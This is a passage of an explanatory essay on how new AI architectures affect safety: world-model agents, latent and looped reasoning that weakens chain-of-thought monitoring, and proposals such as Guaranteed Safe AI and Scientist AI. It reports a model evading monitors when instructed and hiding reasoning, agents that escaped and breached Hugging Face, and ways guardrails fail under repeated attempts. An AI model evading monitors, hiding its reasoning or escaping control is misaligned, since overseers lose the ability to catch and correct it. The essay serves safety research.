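Byrnes shows convincingly that neither plan specifies a safe objective. He doesn't show that no safe objective exists, and he thinks one probably does. The disagreement depends mainly on whether engineers will still be able to learn from failures once the planner is powerful. LeCun's confidence makes sense if engineers can make AI safe the way they make aircraft safe, by improving the design after each accident. But a powerful planner, unlike an aircraft, might hide its faults from investigators.

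Rewarding only short-term results is one way to keep the planner weaker. Byrnes thinks this might reduce an agent's interest in seizing power, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Silver and Sutton also see a benefit in effective strategies that people can't understand, while other DeepMind researchers, who developed a safety technique called MONA, regard such strategies as a danger.

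### Safety methods without human text

Pretraining a language model on polite refusals makes it more likely to write them. Byrnes argues that an agent with a separate world model would instead learn from the same text that people sometimes refuse politely. He compares this to seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. Human data would thus help such an agent predict people without making it behave like them.

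If he is right, kindness would be weaker evidence of good motives in such an agent than in a language model, which learns much of its behaviour from people. How much weaker would depend on how developers build the agent. They could start with a language model, much as AlphaProof started from human proofs, and then add a world model and rewards from experience. Some human habits might then remain.

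Monitoring the chain of thought would help less too. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thinking, and expect agents to find more efficient ones. LeCun's agent would compare predicted states made of numbers, so a monitor that reads text would need a translator. Training on human feedback would also be less effective. Developers can tell a language model in ordinary words what they want, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the reward function of such an agent has to be written in code. He also doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs would work well for such agents.

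Sandboxing, access limits and action monitors would still apply, because they don't depend on how the system works internally. For example, a bank can cap payments by any kind of agent. Evaluation before release would also still apply, as long as the agent did not keep learning afterwards.

Interpretability researchers would have to adapt their tools, but the new designs might make part of their work easier. In a language model, knowledge and preferences are mixed in the same parameters. In LeCun's design, as Byrnes points out, the world model and the critic are separate, and researchers know where each is stored. They could look up the outcome the tea robot predicted for each route and the score it gave that outcome. If they could also interpret the critic well enough, they could check directly whether it favours the plans its designers intended, even if the fixed cost was imperfect. Some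 researchers also hope to use a world model to prove that a plan is safe.

Byrnes told a reader that he reads many articles about aligning language models and finds most of them irrelevant to his work, and that a recent post of his own would be useless to people who work on language models. This is one researcher's impression, and it concerns alignment, not containment. But it suggests that research on giving AI good goals may transfer poorly between these forms of AI. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of researchers in AGI safety and alignment concentrate on language models.

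### How far the designs have come

Learned world models work well in games and have begun to work for robots. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a JEPA pretrained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen before. The robot received a picture of the goal, and its objective was to make the predicted state as close to that picture as possible.

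The experiment tested perception, the world model and the search for actions. It hardly tested the intrinsic cost, on which LeCun's safety claim depends, because moving a cup across a table doesn't require anyone to specify a drive to be kind. In 2022, Meta AI also left open how exactly to train the critic and use the short-term memory.

Investors are now funding more ambitious attempts. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience*, a blog post from March 2026, reports that the company was raising around a billion dollars in its first round, a record for a European start-up. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes a plan to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. This would be a more radical break than AlphaProof,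 and would remove the human habits that Byrnes thinks make language models relatively safe.

Such an agent might count as a new paradigm under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but not under DeepMind's broader definition. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent can acquire general abilities this way.

Work on the objective has moved more slowly. Byrnes was still looking for a way to give AI human-like social drives in July 2026, when he published notes on the approach.

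### Are language models a dead end?

In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called language models that write one token after another "doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

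The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. But a model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct mistakes, and the error rate can also fall. METR measured 12 hours of human work for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 72,000 tokens at Aschenbrenner's conversion of 100 tokens a minute. To complete half of such tasks, a model would need an unrecovered error rate of about one in 100,000 tokens. The conversion is rough and METR's estimate is uncertain, but the calculation shows that long tasks are possible if errors are rare enough or the model can repair them.

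Some of LeCun's other objections to language models have held up better than others. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that they lack understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that they spend the same computation on every response. Models with a chain of thought spend more computation on some answers than on others. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. Engineers have added memory through notes and other software, although the network itself usually stays the same.

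LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, because these successes come from software and simple games, and none shows that a language model could learn to drive in 20 hours. He expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably through other architectures, and progress in language models does not rule that out.

The same progress fits Silver and Sutton's position better. They wrote that learning only from human data was reaching its limits, and cited DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning as an early sign of the change they expected. Since the later stages of training have grown so much, language models may have kept improving partly because developers made them more like the agents Silver and Sutton describe.

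In that case, safety researchers may not see a clear switch from one form of AI to another. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models still got most of their abilities from imitation, but were becoming slightly more callous as reinforcement learning contributed more. If this continues, methods that rely on human habits could become less effective with each generation of language models, even if LeCun's and Silver's companies never succeed.

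## Models that reason without readable text

A language model could stop reasoning in human language without becoming the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe. Engineers would only have to let it reuse its internal activations where it now writes words. It would still be a large network that learned from data, so the paradigm would not have changed under Google DeepMind's definition. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have less text to read, or none.

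### Why the written steps are informative

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, and the largest models probably have about 100 layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so one pass allows a limited number of sequential steps. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes how developers have got around this limit since 2024. The model writes an intermediate result as text, then reads it on the next pass and continues from there.

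Suppose the building firm's agent has to total 40 invoices with different discounts. It can't do this in one pass, so it writes subtotals. If it also planned to hide a payment to a false supplier, and the plan took many steps, it would have to write out parts of that plan too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research for the point that written steps are optional when a task is easy but become a necessary part of the computation when it is hard enough.

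People can read a model's reasoning steps because pretraining taught the model to predict human writing. The words therefore tend to keep their ordinary meanings, but further training could change that.

### Feeding back numbers instead of words

Each pass of a language model produces a long list of numbers called the last hidden state. Normally the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token, picks one token and feeds it back in. Coconut, the model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), instead feeds the hidden state itself back as the next input. This is latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers.

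The hidden state can hold much more information than a token. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. These sizes are illustrative, and a network would not use all of that capacity.

A model that reasons in words has to commit to one next step at a time. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector could encode several possible next steps, so Coconut, which reasons in vectors, could explore them side by side. It did better than written reasoning on certain logic tasks that need a lot of searching, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. The researchers did not claim an advantage on every kind of reasoning, and a person can't read Coconut's steps.

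Written reasoning can still help train such models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a method where a student model that reasons in vectors learns from a teacher model that reasons in words. The student learns to give the correct answer and to match the teacher's internal activations at particular steps.

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the hidden steps inside the production of each token. The first layers turn the text into a representation *e*. A block of layers *R* then updates a state *s*, which starts as random noise, again and again:

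*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁).

After the last loop, the final layers turn the state into a token. The block uses the same parameters every time, so the model can run more loops on a hard problem without adding parameters. This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

Geiping and colleagues called their test model, Huginn, a proof of concept. It had 3.5 billion parameters. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on a looped programming model, Huginn could run up to 50 loops, at which point it used about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. More loops greatly improved its reasoning, and it needed no special training examples. But each loop takes another pass through the block, which slows its answers, and the usual way of storing intermediate results takes more memory with every loop.

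| Design | What goes back into the network | What a person can read | Cost of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The chosen token | Every intermediate step | A longer text |
| Coconut | The last hidden state | Only the text before and after the hidden steps | More hidden steps in the model's context |
| Recurrent depth | The state of the looped block, before each token | The usual text, with more hidden computation behind each token | More time, and usually more memory |

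*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) develops another recurrent model, trained only on its final output. This removes the need for examples of good intermediate steps, but the training also does nothing to make those steps resemble human writing.

Larger models have so far used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a LessWrong post, reports that Ouro, a 2025 model, used four, while Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that appeared in July 2026 and was the largest published looped model at the time, used two. The figures come from an AI-written literature summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. Still, *LoopCoder-v2* also recommends looping only once. Published research therefore gives developers a reason to add a little hidden computation, but not yet to replace written reasoning with it.

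### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. Critics objected mainly to the precedent, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

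Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the reply with a four-layer network. If the signal goes through the second and third layers three times, it passes through eight layers. This is no harder to monitor than an ordinary eight-layer network, which nobody would have called a breach.

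Pachocki's comparison is right, because the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on how much computation happens between one readable token and the next. But loops are easier to add than layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary network has to train one, which is slow and expensive, whereas Huginn could use 64 loops though it was rarely trained with that many. A developer who limits the loops for safety might therefore easily raise the limit later, and a competitor might never set one. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation, so developers have a financial incentive to use them.

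Outsiders could check such assurances if companies published a measure of hidden depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one, building on work at Google DeepMind. It counts the longest chain of basic operations that never passes through readable text. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *n* tokens, the depth is roughly

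*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Writing a longer chain of thought does not raise the figure, because every token interrupts the hidden chain. Running the whole network twice per token would double it to 17,200. A Coconut-style model that took 1,000 hidden steps would reach 8.6 million.

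Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, found that no openly available model with written reasoning scored above 17,000. A developer can calculate the score before training, while the design is still easy to change. But the score doesn't capture most of what later training does to the text, so a model with a low score could still write misleading reasoning.

One informal test suggests that Astra can do more between tokens than Pachocki's comparison implies. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, describes a test in which each model had to work through a series of small sums without writing anything down. The series Astra could complete half the time was about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Better training could explain some of this, and the post does not present the result as proof.

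### What developers promised and reported

Some of the people in this dispute had earlier signed the same paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The signatories included Pachocki, other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can catch a system's misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues called the monitorability of written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity and asked for more research and investment. They also recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it, but did not ask anyone to rule out a design.

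In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether models can change their written reasoning on request, for instance by reasoning through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't do this will probably also find it hard to disguise a plan in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

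Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the success rates for controlling reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens as 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because longer texts are harder to control.

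When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed its misbehaviour. These tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitoring when told to, not how often it tries. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But if monitors miss more, a drop in flags is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model misbehaves less, at least where the flags depend on its written reasoning.

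The trend may extend beyond one model. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

### Losses from training and losses from architecture

Written reasoning can become less useful even if the network's design stays the same, for example when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless or is very short. OpenAI has accidentally graded written reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded after investigating that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring and reported that it reduced the reviewer's concern by 80 percent.

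A model's architecture can cause a different loss of readable reasoning by letting the model do more of the task before it writes anything. The text may then be honest but contain less of the reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what models can do without written reasoning and how much they can control what they write. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improved what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor in some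 tests.

In the March study, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had the opposite effect, cutting control more than tenfold. Both results can be true if the effect depends on how developers train the model, but then nobody can assume that the next round of training will be harmless.

Under OpenAI's distinction, Astra's greater control over its text appears to result from training, while its success at arithmetic without written steps could come from pretraining, architecture or both. Redwood Research considers the cause of the overall decline unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

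The cause matters because developers may be able to reverse a loss from training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity is mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is what remains after reading the chain of thought. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to please one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through compression or training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method could also be tried on a looped model, which still writes text, but Coconut's hidden steps contain no text to reward.

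### Avoid, measure or translate

Developers could decline to use designs that hide more of the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. A change that halves the cost of every answer is harder to reject, especially if competitors adopt it. Kokotajlo therefore urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard could include a cap on hidden depth.

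Companies can also gain some monitorability by using more computation. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the longer text makes it slower and more expensive to run.

If developers adopt such designs, they can at least measure how much monitorability they lose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and how much of the reasoning it contains (coverage). Any capable language model can do the scoring. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers need to know which dangerous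 things a model can do without written reasoning. These tests can show that monitoring has become unreliable, but developers would still need something to replace it.

Monitoring these models would probably require reading their internal numbers. OpenAI already uses probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, alongside AI reviewers that read its reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through this system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The reviewers could read the agents' written reasoning, so the replay doesn't show how well probes would work alone. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company,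 analyse its models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Looped models may be easier to read than their critics fear. Ouro can stop after any number of loops, so its state after each loop already corresponds to a token. One commenter under *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent* read these tokens and found that more than 95 percent stayed the same from loop to loop. A monitor could concentrate on the ones that changed. But many of those changes affected only phrasing, and a monitor couldn't tell from the tokens alone why they changed.

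*A Concrete Roadmap* suggests training another model to translate hidden reasoning into text. Someone would then have to check the translations. Rudin doubts explanations that are right 90 percent of the time, and that doubt would apply to the translations too.

### Was the text ever reliable?

Some critics think developers should never have relied on written reasoning. What a model writes can differ from how it reached its answer, so readable text may give people false confidence. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion called written reasoning a fundamentally unsound basis for safety. Korbak and colleagues had conceded that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and recommended monitoring only alongside other methods.

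A monitor can still catch a harmful action when the written reasoning misstates some of what led to it. If the building firm's agent gives a false reason for choosing a supplier but also writes down the unfamiliar bank account it intends to pay, the monitor has enough information to stop the payment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Written reasoning also helped investigators reconstruct the July attack.

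The critics have a stronger case about tasks that take little reasoning, because a model can complete them without writing anything revealing. OpenAI's own findings suggest that the risk of evasion lies mostly in these tasks. Which tasks take little reasoning depends on the model. For example, a sum that GPT-4 had to write out may take Astra a single pass. As models do more between tokens, whether through loops, more layers or better training, they can do a growing share of their work without writing out their reasoning.

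## Architectures proposed because they would be safer

Developers can choose a form of AI for safety reasons, for example by rejecting a design that hides too much of a model's reasoning. Some researchers want to go much further and develop new designs mainly because they would be safer. If they succeed, safety researchers will have helped choose the future form of AI as well as predict it.

Two readers of Gauthier's 2018 essay on the paradigmatic gap suggested that safety work might itself cause the paradigm change he was warning about. Gauthier agreed that some kinds of work could. For example, graffiti on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car, and a system that withstands every such trick might have to work very differently. But he doubted that the word "safety" added anything, and thought the label was a distraction at best. A car that misreads stop signs is bad at driving, so researchers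 could just as well describe the work as improving machine learning.

Training on human feedback fits his view fairly well. As Delaney and colleagues point out, researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to use it. Gauthier's doubt is less convincing for designs that give up something customers want, such as the ability to act alone, because nobody would build those just to do machine learning better.

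### Proofs instead of tests

Testers can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI needs the kind of theory that made bridges safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

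The paper describes a family of designs called Guaranteed Safe AI, which have three parts:

| Part | What it does | In a water tank | In a household assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | An equation for the water level | A model of the home and the people in it |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | The level stays between two marks | Nobody comes to harm |
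| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't | Checks two inequalities | Has to cover everything the assistant might do |

Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require a new technique, because the AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check what it does. Some versions, though, would replace the network with program code that is easier to verify.

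### A controller for a water tank

Suppose that an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The specification requires the water level, *h*, to stay between 20 and 100 centimetres. Each minute, the AI chooses a pump setting, *u*, which adds between 0 and 10 centimetres. The town uses an unknown amount, *d*, which the world model assumes is between 2 and 6 centimetres. The level a minute later is

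*h* + *u* − *d*.

The verifier checks the two extremes. If the town uses as much as possible, *h* + *u* − 6 must be at least 20. If it uses as little as possible, *h* + *u* − 2 must be at most 100. The verifier therefore permits a setting only if

26 − *h* ≤ *u* ≤ 102 − *h*.

The pump must add at least 4 centimetres when the level is at 22 centimetres, and at most 3 when it is at 99. Every level from 20 to 100 has at least one permitted setting, because the pump can add the 6 centimetres needed at the bottom and can stop at the top. So if the level starts within the limits, it will still be within them after one minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. A neural network can choose among the permitted settings to save electricity, and the proof holds whichever setting it chooses.

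But the proof covers only tanks that behave like the model. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 15 centimetres a minute, the level falls by at least 5 centimetres a minute even with the pump at full power. If the gauge sticks at 60 centimetres, the verifier will keep allowing full power, and when the town is using little water, the real level will pass 100 centimetres in the sixth minute. Every setting passed the check and the mathematics was correct. LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness, because they score outcomes that a learned world model predicts.

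Dalrymple and colleagues include this risk in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, its chance of running without an error is about 99.9 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. One remedy is to verify the system for a short period and require a new check before it continues.

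Another way to detect a fault is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. At full power, the level should rise by 4 to 8 centimetres a minute, so if the gauge hasn't moved after one minute, there is a fault and a simpler backup controller can take over. Switching the system off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup that can bring it to a stop, and the proof for that backup should depend on weaker assumptions about the road.

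### A predictor without goals

Dalrymple and colleagues don't specify how the AI covered by their guarantee would work. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also wants to change the AI's design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that great ability is especially dangerous when combined with agency, the capacity to change the world in pursuit of goals. They propose Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world but not to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty.

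Scientist AI would also learn from text differently than a language model does. A language model trained on many emails saying "we have changed our bank" learns to write such emails. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, Scientist AI's training data would record a contested claim only as something a particular person said. The system would have to estimate from other evidence whether the claim is true. Its probabilities should be well calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rates at 70 percent are true.

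The training aims at what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a theory *T* given the data *D*:

*P*(*T* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *T*) *P*(*T*) / *P*(*D*).

Suppose that the building firm's agent wants to pay an invoice into a supplier's new bank account. With invented numbers, Scientist AI might start with a 90 percent probability that the change is genuine and 10 percent that it is fraud. The email announcing the change came from a slightly misspelt address. That has a probability of 5 percent if the change is genuine and 80 percent if it is fraud. The probability of fraud is now

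(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

If the firm accepts at most a 1 percent risk of losing the money, Scientist AI blocks the payment. It would do so even if the probability of fraud were only 5 percent, because it weighs every plausible theory instead of acting on the most likely one.

Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and people decide in advance how much risk they accept. Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help researchers design experiments, and eventually to help build more intelligent AI safely.

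Scientist AI might still influence the world through its predictions. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her win. If training rewarded the system when its forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective separate from the system's effects on the world. Users could also ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence.

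LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this approach. Training would reward the system only for how well its theories explain the data, never for the consequences of its answers. LawZero argues that to cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in the training would push it to do that. LawZero concludes that, under certain conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

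How useful this is depends on how closely real training can meet those conditions. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But calculating the Bayesian posterior exactly is usually impractical, so a neural network has to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail would be needed most.

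Developers also can't supply training examples for facts that nobody has observed, such as whether another AI intends to deceive its owner. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes that the system express such hidden causes in ordinary language, so people can read and ask about them.

### What LawZero and Safeguarded AI have done

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Even the larger sum is about 4 percent of what Silver's company was raising in its first round. Bengio wants to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading models. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and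 testing core components of Scientist AI at scale, according to LawZero (2026). At that point, LawZero had a design and a safety argument but had not announced a finished system.

The British research funder ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

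The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. But general models improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

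ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds in a new plan from May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

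The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that help AI agents write software with proofs of its correctness, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. An earlier American defence programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board, but writing the proofs took a lot of work. AI may greatly reduce that work.

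Ammann also wants to verify neural networks that control physical systems. Anyone can work out by hand which pump settings are safe for the water tank, but this may be impossible for a network that controls a power grid. AI could search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. For example, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. If that number always falls as the system moves, the system will settle down instead of running out of control. Finding such a function can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it with fairly little computation.

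The programme has moved away from trying to choose the form of AI. It set out to change how developers release powerful AI, and now mainly helps to protect other systems from it. But its tools may transfer unusually well between forms of AI, because a program that checks proofs works the same way whether a transformer, a looped model or a person wrote the software. The programme still depends on AI agents being reliable enough to help, and Ammann's open questions include whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

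### Writing down the world and what counts as harm

The water tank is easy because only its level matters. A household assistant would need a model of people and a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both are very difficult. People disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can choose something easier to measure, but a capable planner could game it, like the agent with the fitness tracker in Byrnes's example. Designers may also have to choose between a model of human behaviour that is easy to understand and one that is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a model with both qualities would itself be an AGI.

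They answer that a model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and require the system to be safe across the whole range. The tank model treats the town's water use this way. But allowing for too wide a range can make a system useless. If engineers extended the tank model's range to 15 centimetres a minute to cover burst pipes, no controller could guarantee to keep the water above the lower limit, because the pump adds at most 10. A self-driving car that had to allow for any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment could hardly drive anywhere.

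Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it should be possible to build an accurate world model. But such a model could exist inside a machine without people being able to understand it or use it in a proof. A better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Testing, for example, assumes that the world after release will resemble the one in which the testers worked. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit.

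Designers can also start with problems that don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car as a whole must avoid collisions, without defining correct pedestrian recognition. The approach therefore suits bounded services like Drexler's much better than drop-in workers with open-ended jobs.

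### Turning a predictor into an agent

Language models also began as predictors, and engineers turned them into agents by adding scaffolding. They could do the same with Scientist AI. A program could use it to predict which of a thousand actions is most likely to increase profits, carry out that action and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even if every prediction were honest.

In its overview of Scientist AI, LawZero argues that agency depends partly on the actions available to a system and whether it is directed towards a goal. Scaffolding can supply both the actions and the goal. LawZero proposes putting the ability to act in separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that withholds answers if their estimated risk is too high. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in its parameters, because people can read the program's goals. But anyone with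 full control of the system could remove the guardrail. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio agrees that people could misuse even a safe method, and that the technical work also needs strong governance.

A guardrail can also fail if an agent keeps trying. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 10,000 harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Byrnes raised a similar problem with planners that search for mistakes in their own cost module. An operator could limit the number of attempts and investigate an agent after repeated rejections.

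Bengio told the Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, TRT World reports. Its developers would therefore have to keep improving it as agents improved. Someone could also turn the guardrail, which is a predictor, into an agent about as capable as the ones it was meant to control.

### Competition from cheaper designs

A safer design makes little difference if nobody uses it. Bengio acknowledges that most leading AI companies still prioritize autonomous agents, which could bring quick profits and lower costs. Only two of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about safety by design, a category that included Guaranteed Safe AI, agent foundations and brain emulation. Some researchers consider brain emulation safer because an emulation would think more like a person.

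The companies have little incentive to do this research because its results are distant and uncertain and it attracts little public attention. Governments can't easily require speculative work. The resulting systems might also be less capable at first. Silva's newer count of conference papers covers only one part of the category, agent foundations, whose share was below 1 percent in 2025. Neither count measures public funding such as ARIA's, which is substantial for a field this small.

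Dalrymple and colleagues reply that guarantees could become cheaper than tests. Developers have to repeat their tests for each new system, but they can reuse specifications and verification tools. Suppose that thorough tests cost £1 million per system, while verification costs £10 million to develop and then £100,000 per system. Verification would be cheaper overall from the twelfth system onwards. But one company would have to pay the £10 million, and its competitors would benefit if it shared the tools. This is a good argument for public funding.

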